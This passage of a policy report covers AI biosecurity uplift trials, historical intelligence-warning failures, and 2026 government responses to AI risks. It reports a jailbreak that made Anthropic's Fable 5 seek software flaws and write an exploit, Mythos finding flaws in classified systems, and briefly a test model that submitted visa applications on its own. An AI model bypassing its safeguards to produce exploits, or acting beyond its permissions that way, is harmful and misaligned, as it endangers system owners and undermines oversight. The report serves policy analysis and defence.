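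On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Because OpenAI had made many comparisons, it set a stricter standard for each one to guard against chance findings. It noted that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It added that the usual statistical rules are designed to prevent false alarms, while in this field missing a real threat could do far more harm.

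The tripwire also had no agreed threshold. OpenAI tried counting answers that scored at least eight out of ten, but acknowledged that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Neither organization had asked anyone to do laboratory work, and Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought both might have overstated their reassuring conclusions.

### Safeguards before proof

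In March 2025, Anthropic reported that within a year Claude had gone from below the level of world-class virologists to comfortably above it on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Claude was still worse than experts at interpreting scientific figures. In a small experiment, novices with the newest model wrote somewhat better plans than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps.

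Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards anyway. Its rules at the time required them if a model crossed the threshold or if the company could not establish that the model was far enough below it. The safeguards included filters that checked questions and answers as people used the model, and more than 100 measures to prevent theft of the model.

OpenAI took a similar step that summer. In June, its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said it was not acceptable to wait for a biological threat before deciding how strong safeguards should be. The company acknowledged that its tests relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make biological weapons. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself, and treated it as High in biology. A model is High if it can meaningfully help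 a novice with basic training create a known kind of biological or chemical threat.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and its tests gave mixed results. The agent scored above the human average on questions about virology experiments but below a typical scientist on questions about faulty laboratory procedures. Outside specialists found that it could save experienced researchers days of work but gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI's main argument was that small improvements add up, so a company that compares each model only with the one before may never see a jump large enough to act on. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way in August.

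Both companies acted because leaving out needed safeguards would do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do one unit of harm, and missing safeguards on a dangerous model do 200. Safeguards are then worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in 200. Waiting for proof would have meant waiting months for a laboratory trial, or waiting for an attack.

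This reasoning justifies the decisions but makes them hard to score. A company that acts on a 5% chance of danger is not wrong if the danger turns out to be absent, and neither company published the probability it had in mind.

### What novices managed in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind so far, which the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. Participants worked for eight weeks, with safety training but no teacher, on five tasks that were harmless stand-ins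 for steps in making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Another paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested novices on biology questions and programming tasks at a computer. The table shows its result on the written virology test beside the laboratory results.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: finished all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
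| Laboratory: finished the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |
| Computer: average score on the virology test | 5.1% | 27.7% |

In the main laboratory result, five of 76 people finished in one group and four of 77 in the other, far too few to show whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also got further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large benefit in mid-2025,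 but not against a modest one.

### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

The same generation of models did extremely well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts write the questions on such a test, and they have already identified the problem and described it in the right terms. A novice in the lab has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognize a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

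Long procedures also magnify small failures. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, each step has to work the first time, and a novice gets each one right 75% of the time. The chance of finishing is about 6%. If AI raises the success rate at each step to 80%, the chance of finishing nearly doubles to about 11%, but a trial of this size would probably miss the difference. Real novices can repeat a failed step, so the effect is weaker in practice.

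The participants' views suggest that hands-on skill mattered. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis for SecureBio and RAND by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. This affects how long the reassuring result will last, because a new model can correct bad advice at once, much faster than it can help a novice develop hands-on skill.

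Others doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their colleagues' laboratory experience that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety tests create a false sense of security when they rely on inexperience as a barrier. One of their main examples is a Norwegian extremist who managed complicated chemistry to make a bomb. His case proves that such a person can exist, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. The trial did measure how often novices fail, and most of them could not complete the full set of core tasks.

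That rate goes out of date quickly. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February. GPT-5, the newest model in the trial, was available to participants only for the last two weeks and was more than 15 months old by December 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Better advice need not mean better laboratory work, but nobody can assume that the 5.2% still holds. Users also become better at getting help from AI. Testers have also begun to measure how much a model can do without a novice carrying out the steps. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory procedure GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone.

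Trials of novices also do not measure how much AI helps trained people. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists gained more than students, though the biologists also had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. Such research can have legitimate purposes, so the cases do not establish that anyone was making a weapon, but they suggest that a warning system built around novices could focus on the wrong people.

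### Scoring Amodei's forecast

Amodei's forecast period, July 2025 to July 2026, has ended. Amodei predicted what AI would be able to do, not that anyone would use it, so the lack of an attack does not refute the forecast. But "substantial risk" could mean 10% or 60%, and the "missing pieces" were secret, so outsiders cannot check whether AI has filled them all in.

Amodei's forecast can still be tested despite his condition about guardrails, because testers can turn off the safeguards companies added and see what the model would have done without them. Active Site's trial did this right at the start of his forecast period. Most novices still could not finish, which is evidence against the two-year version of the forecast, at least for people with no training. No comparable trial has tested the models of July 2026, so the three-year version remains open.

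Amodei was right that progress would be fast enough to force a decision. Almost two years after he testified, his own company could no longer rule out that its model was dangerous enough to need the stronger safeguards, and OpenAI reached a similar position two months later. This only partly supports him, because both companies were judging their own models against thresholds they had written. On balance, he got the direction right, but his main claim is unresolved.

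### Milestones short of an attack

Forecasters can be scored on harmless experiments if they commit to numbers first. Before Active Site's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters and 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology to predict them. The forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite were that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters were too optimistic about the novices and much too optimistic about AI's help. Future warnings could name similar milestones, with a date and a probability for each:

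- **Novices with AI finish a fixed set of harmless laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices without it.** This is the most direct measure, but it is expensive. If 6.6% finish without AI, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, which is four times as many as Active Site had.
- **A new model gives correct advice on a set share of the problems that defeated novices in an earlier trial.** Specialists could check this for each new model without running another eight-week trial. It would reveal when bad advice stops being a barrier, but not whether novices can follow good advice.
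- **An open-weight model matches the biology scores at which Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards.** From then on, people could get similar help from a model whose filters they can remove. Amodei warned the Senate about this in 2023, but gave no date.
- **Independent specialists confirm that someone seeking a biological weapon got important help from AI that was not available elsewhere.** This would be the closest thing to an attack, and it would test whether the danger extends beyond the laboratory. But companies would have to let outsiders examine their records, and a lack of confirmed cases might only mean that people were using open models that nobody monitors.

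## When a warning leads to action and when it does not

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse without proof that their models were dangerous. Governments, by contrast, have often failed to act on good evidence that an attack was coming. Those failures had different causes and need different remedies.

### Noise at Pearl Harbor

Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024) recounts that in American war games before the Second World War, the officers who played Japan opened with a carrier air attack on Pearl Harbor, the naval base in Hawaii. In December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, a commander in Hawaii, also told his superiors that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike there. Japan made such an attack on 7 December 1941 and still took the base by surprise.

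Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, gave the classic explanation of missed warnings in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She argued that the United States had plenty of relevant evidence, partly because its codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. Analysts missed the signals of the attack among a much larger amount of noise, meaning evidence that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to report where each warship lay in the harbour. Japan was also asking its consuls in other ports about ships, so the request pointed to Pearl Harbor less clearly than it seems to now.

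The signs were no clearer in the last days before the attack. On 27 November the Navy warned its commanders of an "aggressive move in any direction", and its analysts in Hawaii expected the target to be Malaya. To protect the sources, commanders had orders to share the warning with as few people as possible, so the Army's intelligence staff in Hawaii did not get it. When the Japanese carriers stopped using their radios, the fleet's intelligence officer assumed they were still in home waters. About an hour before the attack, radar operators reported a large group of aircraft. The lieutenant on duty told them to ignore it because he was expecting American bombers from the mainland.

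Copple thinks all this was ample warning and that the commanders were waiting for something clearer. Wohlstetter is kinder to them, because each of these signs had an innocent explanation that would have been correct on most other days. On either view, an offensive unit has a problem because its important result will arrive among many others, as Anthropic's June 2025 report on multistage attacks did.

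### A belief that explained the evidence away

Israel's intelligence officers saw Egyptian troops gathering beside the Suez Canal in autumn 1973 and decided that they did not matter. The officers believed Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep inside Egypt. This belief became known as "the Concept". General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, therefore watched Egypt's airfields and judged that its air force could not act before that winter.

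Copple explains that Egypt's leaders expected to lose too many aircraft in an opening air strike, so they changed their plan and decided to send ground troops across the canal first. They had also held an invasion exercise near the canal every year since the late 1960s so that Israeli analysts would get used to seeing troops there. About a week before the war, Egypt called up reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October Israeli analysts learned that it had sent 20,000 of them home.

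This deception worked because it made the most visible evidence nearly useless. Suppose Egypt was certain to mass troops before a war but also massed them in nine peaceful years out of ten. Seeing the troops would then raise a 5% chance of war to only about 5.5%. Israeli analysts needed evidence that an exercise could not explain, and they got some on 4 and 5 October, when the Soviet Union suddenly flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. But they believed in the Concept so strongly that they held to it even then.

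Israel needed 48 hours to call up its reserves and had counted on getting that much notice. Its leaders ordered a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October 1973, about five hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. The order came about 43 hours too late.

An official inquiry then recommended giving more room to dissent, and military intelligence created its devil's advocate unit. Israel still failed in a similar way in October 2023. More than a year before the attack, it had obtained a Hamas plan for an assault from Gaza, known as Jericho Wall, that closely resembled what Hamas went on to do. Copple reports that officials in Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spying agency, dismissed the plan as "aspirational". They thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities and that fear of Israel's response would deter the group. According to The New York Times, an analyst in the unit objected in July 2023 that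 a recent Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario imaginary and advised waiting patiently.

Israel therefore had the plan, an analyst who believed it and a unit whose job was to challenge accepted views. None of these required the people who held the accepted view to say what evidence would change their minds. If they had done so in advance, they might have treated the July exercise as evidence.

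### Findings that nobody had to act on

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, had a red team that produced clear results. The agency set it up after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Its members tried to get weapons and fake bombs past airport security. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the commission on the September 2001 attacks that the team had succeeded up to 90% of the time.

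The team reported to FAA managers, but the airlines ran the checkpoints, usually through contractors they had chosen for their low prices. Nobody had to fix a weakness just because the team had found it. After the attacks, Dzakovic filed a formal complaint. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles such complaints, concluded that the FAA had managed the program badly enough to endanger the public. Investigators did not confirm his charge that managers had deliberately covered up the findings.

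Better checkpoints might not have stopped the hijackers. They seem to have carried small knives, and the rules at the time let passengers take blades of less than four inches on board. So the warning the FAA ignored was accurate, but it did not quite describe what happened. Eligible Receiver 97 had a better outcome partly because its sponsor could make others respond to it.

### Specific warnings and willing listeners

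In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer, compared failures like these with attacks that intelligence had helped to stop. He concluded that a warning must be specific enough to act on and that the leaders who receive it must be receptive, meaning they already take the threat seriously and trust the people reporting it. He found that broad strategic warning is fairly common but seldom prompts anyone to act.

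Before the Battle of Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers knew that Japan was about to attack a place its messages called AF. They suspected this was Midway, so they arranged for the base there to report by radio that it was short of fresh water. Japanese messages soon reported that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had taken over the Pacific Fleet after Pearl Harbor, trusted his intelligence staff over doubters in Washington and sent his carriers to wait for the Japanese.

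Dahl's theory depends on receptiveness, which is hard to judge fairly afterwards. A historian who knows that Nimitz acted will easily find signs that he was open to the warning. Specific warnings also tend to come late, which leaves time to move existing ships but not to build new ones.

Offensive units' laboratory tests give only broad warnings about attackers, the kind leaders tend to ignore, but they can be specific about flaws. When a report identifies a flaw in a particular program, the owner can fix it without knowing who might attack or when. That may be why software companies acted on Mythos Preview's findings within weeks, while general warnings about AI and hacking had much less visible effect.

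### Waiting for certainty

American military planners distinguish ambiguous from unambiguous warning, and often write plans that begin with unambiguous warning. Copple describes a meeting at which officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define unambiguous warning and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Copple argues that such warning seldom comes, because enemies deceive and analysts have to interpret whatever they collect, and that planners should therefore write plans that begin on ambiguous evidence.

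Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows that even an excellent warning may achieve little. American and British intelligence agencies gave about three months' notice, and the United States published much of what it knew. Germany and France were still caught off guard because they did not believe that Russian president Vladimir Putin was serious. An essay in The Cipher Brief, by a former US intelligence officer, adds that governments imposed the most important sanctions and greatly increased arms deliveries only after Russian troops had crossed the border. The author was running a company's intelligence team at the time. The team made the same forecast, and the company moved its people before the invasion.

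The essay gives three reasons why warnings fail to lead to action. Leaders have little practice in using probabilities, no office is responsible for turning a warning into a decision, and an official who acts on a false alarm takes the blame alone, while many people share the blame for a disaster.

A simple example shows how strong that last incentive can be. Suppose a warning has a 30% chance of being right, and the country would lose 10 units by preparing and 100 if the disaster struck while it was unprepared. The country should prepare, because waiting has an expected loss of 30. But suppose the official who orders the preparations would take all 10 units of blame if nothing happened, and would share the 100 units of blame for a disaster equally with 19 other people. The official's expected blame is then 7 units for acting and 1.5 for waiting.

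Waiting can still be reasonable. Israel partly mobilized in spring 1973 over an earlier alarm, at considerable expense, and no war came. In early 2022, some American officials argued that sanctions on Russia would lose their deterrent effect if imposed before an invasion of Ukraine. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as moving staff, testing backups or having a repair ready to install.

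### Two accounts of the NSA's test

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and Cyber Command. Warner made the remark while arguing that the government should have to test the strongest models before release.

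An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which appears in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run the test together, and that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours. That did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

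The senator's version spread faster. The Economist quoted it, and people on social media turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a break-in. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then said it would be a mistake to take the remark literally, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and regretted not saying so. International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that the only public source for the stronger claim is a senator repeating what a general told him in private.

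The official's account is safer to rely on, although it comes from one anonymous person. The owners of the networks need to rank and fix any flaws Mythos found, but they might have to disconnect some systems first if it could get into almost every classified system within hours. Nobody has published which networks the testers examined, what help they gave the model or whether the flaws have been fixed, so outsiders cannot tell whether this warning led to action. It had a better chance of doing so than the FAA team's findings, because the NSA is responsible for the security of such networks and can order other agencies to protect them.

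### Eighteen days under export controls

The day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public on 9 June, used the same underlying model with safeguards that sent dangerous questions to weaker models.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers. The order gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

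No public evidence shows that the NSA's test caused the order, although the two came close together. The public explanations concern Fable 5's safeguards, whereas the NSA was deliberately using Mythos to look for flaws. The Next Web also treats the jailbreak, which researchers at Amazon found, as a separate dispute. The jailbreak made Fable 5 look for flaws in software and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Fortune reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the Treasury secretary.

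#### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic objected to the size of the response. It said a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Anthropic argued that the government would stop nearly all new releases if it applied the same standard to everyone. The company said it would support a legal process for blocking unsafe models if it was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

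Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the Amazon report with Amazon and the government. It reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including an OpenAI model and Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 100 security experts had similarly written, in a letter asking the government to lift the order, that the Mythos models were good at such work but "not uniquely good".

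#### The government's case

The government has published little of its reasoning. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials feared misuse of advanced models by military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere. That fear gave them a reasonable argument for acting first. Anthropic had decided that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and Fable differed from it only in its safeguards. An official who heard that someone had bypassed those safeguards could not know how much further the method would go. Losing a product for a few weeks would be a small loss compared with giving every hostile intelligence service the full model.

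The order also led Anthropic to block the reported method in most cases and strengthen Fable's safeguards, though Information Age notes that the new safeguards stop slightly more harmless requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

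#### A fast response to a weak warning

The June report met both of Dahl's conditions. It described a particular method and reached officials who took the danger seriously, and they acted three days after Fable 5's release. But Dahl's conditions only help predict whether leaders will act. They do not guarantee that the action will be good.

The missing step was a comparison with older and freely available models. Testers could have given those models the same tasks, which does not sound slow, but this seems to have happened only after the order. If Anthropic's results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it used, so others could repeat the test.

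The order also cut off people who were looking for threats. Britain's AISI lost access to Mythos, according to Straight Arrow News. Australian security agencies had received a preview version only two weeks earlier and were still waiting for access at the start of July, after Fable had returned. Some American companies kept the preview version throughout. Export controls restrict access by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone is attacking or defending. Straight Arrow News reports that the United States had never before applied such controls directly to an AI model.

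### A warning with the remedy already prepared

The cryptography warning of December 2026 went more smoothly. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses in widely used cryptography before telling the public. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. Three days later the companies announced their findings and their own faster switch. The Record reported that Britain's NCSC, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Neither the agency nor the companies saw an immediate threat to the public.

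The companies did not name the affected algorithms or explain their methods. Most warnings that left out this much would be useless, but organizations could act on this one because the advice was the same whichever algorithms were weak. They only had to speed up a change they were already supposed to make.

That change was ready because governments had been preparing for a different danger. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the most common systems for exchanging keys and signing messages online. The US standards agency, NIST, called for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. NCSC had set a 2035 deadline for British organizations to complete the switch. When AI models found weaknesses using ordinary mathematics, officials could bring those dates forward.

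The effect on D, the time a defence takes, was very large. The first finished standards came about eight years after the call for new algorithms. At that pace, a search that began in December 2026 would have ended in late 2034, with installation still to come. With the standards finished, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to protect their own systems within about seven months. M is unknown because nobody has reported an attack that uses these weaknesses.

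A ready remedy also reduces the harm from a false alarm. If the weaknesses turn out to be less serious than they seemed, the companies will have finished a planned job early. In June, by contrast, a false alarm meant that customers lost a product and defenders lost a tool. There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. International Business Times UK cites a Politico report that Anthropic and the White House were drafting a scale on 18 June, six days after the order. It would consider how far a bypass went, which abilities it exposed and whether it had any practical effect.

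Luck also played a part. On 30 November Anthropic had published a new quantum attack on certain problems in lattice mathematics, the field behind the main replacement standards. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break those standards, though it expected the attack to improve. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards. If the attack had broken them, officials would have had a warning that week with no good remedy.

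The smooth response so far also comes mostly from organizations that control their own computers. A hospital may have to wait until the makers of its equipment support the new standards. Bloomingbit reported that Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the news. Nobody outside the companies and governments knows whether the weaknesses affect Bitcoin, but if they do, no one has the authority to order its users to switch.

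Telling the NSA first has a drawback, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting networks and might prefer that other countries hear about a weakness late. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with it. Such a request can have sound defensive reasons, and the companies' statement announced no pause. But the discovery dates are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the private stage delayed the public warning by days or months.

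### Proposals for a permanent channel

Rebecca Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran Project Bacchus. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she argues that government and industry treated the June dispute as a "pickup game", making up the rules as they went. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent office where cleared staff from companies and government would share secret information. Companies would report suspicious behaviour and worrying test results. Intelligence agencies would tell them what real attackers were trying to get, so that testers would know what to look for.

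Hersman would begin with biological, chemical and nuclear threats, because companies and government already have ways to share information about hacking. She would also keep the centre away from spying and law enforcement. Firewalls would stop officials from using a company's reports to punish it, and a safe harbour would protect companies from some legal claims if they reported in good faith.

That protection addresses the risks of sharing a warning. Export-control law can make it a crime to share information that would help someone build certain weapons, so a laboratory with an alarming result may find it safer to say nothing. Competition law can make rivals nervous about sharing what they know. After June, a company might also reasonably fear that reporting a jailbreak would lead the government to shut down its product.

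Security clearances are also a practical obstacle, because they are slow and go only to American citizens, while many AI researchers are foreign. Hersman suggests a small core of cleared experts, with less secret versions of reports for everyone else. She thinks a fully joint centre with allies would take too long to negotiate.

A centre like Hersman's might well have prevented the worst of the June dispute, since its staff could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before anybody issued an order. It would have helped the FAA's red team less, because the team's managers had the results and did not have to respond. The centre would analyse threats and pass on warnings, but somebody else would still have to decide what to do.

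In *After Mythos*, a playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino propose a list of measurable signs that models are approaching dangerous abilities, with a response agreed in advance for each, such as stricter export controls or more spending on automated defences. They would also make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the central office for information about AI risks. It would work with the government's civilian testing body, whose funding they would raise from $10 million to at least $84 million a year.

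Agreed responses would make officials less afraid of being blamed for a false alarm, because they would be following a rule. But the responses depend on somebody choosing the right signs. Israel's Concept was also a checklist, and it reassured people because Egypt had not met its conditions. A list based on the abilities of the newest models would probably have missed the rise in attacks in autumn 2026, when criminals used cheap models and known flaws. The list should therefore include some signs drawn from real attacks, and people who did not write it should review it regularly.

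Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, made the clearest proposal about who should act. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she called for technical leaders from AI companies and senior security officials to meet weekly as a council. They would ask which plausible explanation of recent incidents was the most dangerous, and what the government should do if it were true. They would send their assessment to one White House official with the power to order tests, call an emergency meeting or take the matter to the president.

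This would make someone responsible for every warning. But a council that has to imagine the worst every week could repeat Team B's mistakes or tire its readers. Easterly would partly guard against this by having each assessment give the evidence for and against its scenarios. Letting the council report that it had found nothing new would also help.

### What Washington has set up

The government had begun to set up formal arrangements before the June dispute. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that lets developers offer their strongest models for government testing for up to 30 days before release. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a memo that soon followed, directing security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and help protect their models. Neither the order nor the memo made testing compulsory.

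In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

A White House task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, followed on 4 October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the head of the Federal Trade Commission among its leaders. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. The charter also called for a report from the president's science advisers covering risks to computer networks and infrastructure, biology, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White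 House’s AI task force gets to work*).

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

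On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company agreed to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

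Several parts of the earlier proposals are present. Clayton's office is the one that Rosen and Covino wanted at the centre, and a single senior official is responsible for the reporting system. But the plan for that system describes companies sending warnings to government, while Hersman also wanted government to send intelligence to companies. The task force has also threatened companies that report late, but has not yet publicly promised to protect those that report early. A company with an ambiguous result could decide it is safest not to investigate it.

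In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the task force to let the six companies set many of their own standards through an industry body. He warns that nobody will trust the companies if they alone decide what safety means and who judges it. He proposes that a national laboratory or similar institution tell them which security dangers to measure, that allies such as AISI have a say, and that rules for how companies report serious incidents be agreed in advance.

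The December deadlines apply only to the companies, not to the officials who receive warnings. Governments could not copy OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, because they cannot make most decisions that quickly. The June order is also a reminder that an automatic shutdown can be a mistake. But governments could require the responsible official to act on a serious warning within a fixed number of days, or record why they did not.

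## How to measure the quality of warnings

An official who must act on a warning, or record why not, needs to know how often the unit behind it has been right. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, pointed out that American intelligence agencies had never systematically measured the accuracy of their own estimates. The agencies checked how analysts wrote their reports and held inquiries after famous mistakes, but neither practice shows how often estimates are wrong. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that most intelligence organizations still did not track their accuracy.

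Resistance from intelligence officers explains part of this. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) reported that many officers preferred critical reviews to measurement, and others thought measurement would take too much work. One official guessed in 1969 that it would mean checking at least 25,000 judgements from nearly 20 years. That is roughly 1,300 a year, which about five people could check if each did one per working day.

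### Scoring probabilities

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

**B = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²**

N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two teams forecast the same ten events, of which seven happen. Team A says 70% for all ten. It misses by 0.3 on each of the seven and by 0.7 on each of the other three, so its score, the average squared miss, is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Team B says 90% for the seven events that happen and 20% for the three that do not, so its score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.019.

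Team A's forecasts have perfect calibration, meaning that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, but they don't help officials choose which events to prepare for. Team B is better at discrimination, which means separating the events that happen from those that don't. Its calibration is slightly worse than Team A's because the events it put at 90% happened every time and those it put at 20% never did.

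Statisticians can split the Brier score to show both qualities:

**B = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error**

Uncertainty is the share of events that happened multiplied by the share that did not, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It depends on the questions, so it is the same for both teams. Team A's score is 0.21 − 0 + 0 = 0.21, and Team B's is 0.21 − 0.21 + 0.019 = 0.019.

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so, and a worse score of 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%. This is useful for a unit whose staff might otherwise overstate a danger to get attention.

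Scores are comparable only when the questions are equally hard. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare predicting a coin toss with predicting whether the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace. The best possible forecaster would score 0.25 on the coin and about 0.07 on the card, even though their skill is the same.

The Brier score doesn't measure how early a forecast was made. A unit that gives an attack a 95% chance the day before it happens scores better than one that gave it 70% a year earlier, though only the earlier forecast left time to build a defence. A unit should therefore report its usable lead times alongside its Brier score.

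### Hits, misses and false alarms

Officials often want a yes or no instead of a probability. For a yes-or-no warning, a hit is a warning of a real threat, a miss is a threat that came without warning, and a false alarm is a warning of a threat that did not come.

Suppose two in every 100 model releases are truly dangerous. A team catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Over 1,000 releases its record would look like this:

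| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
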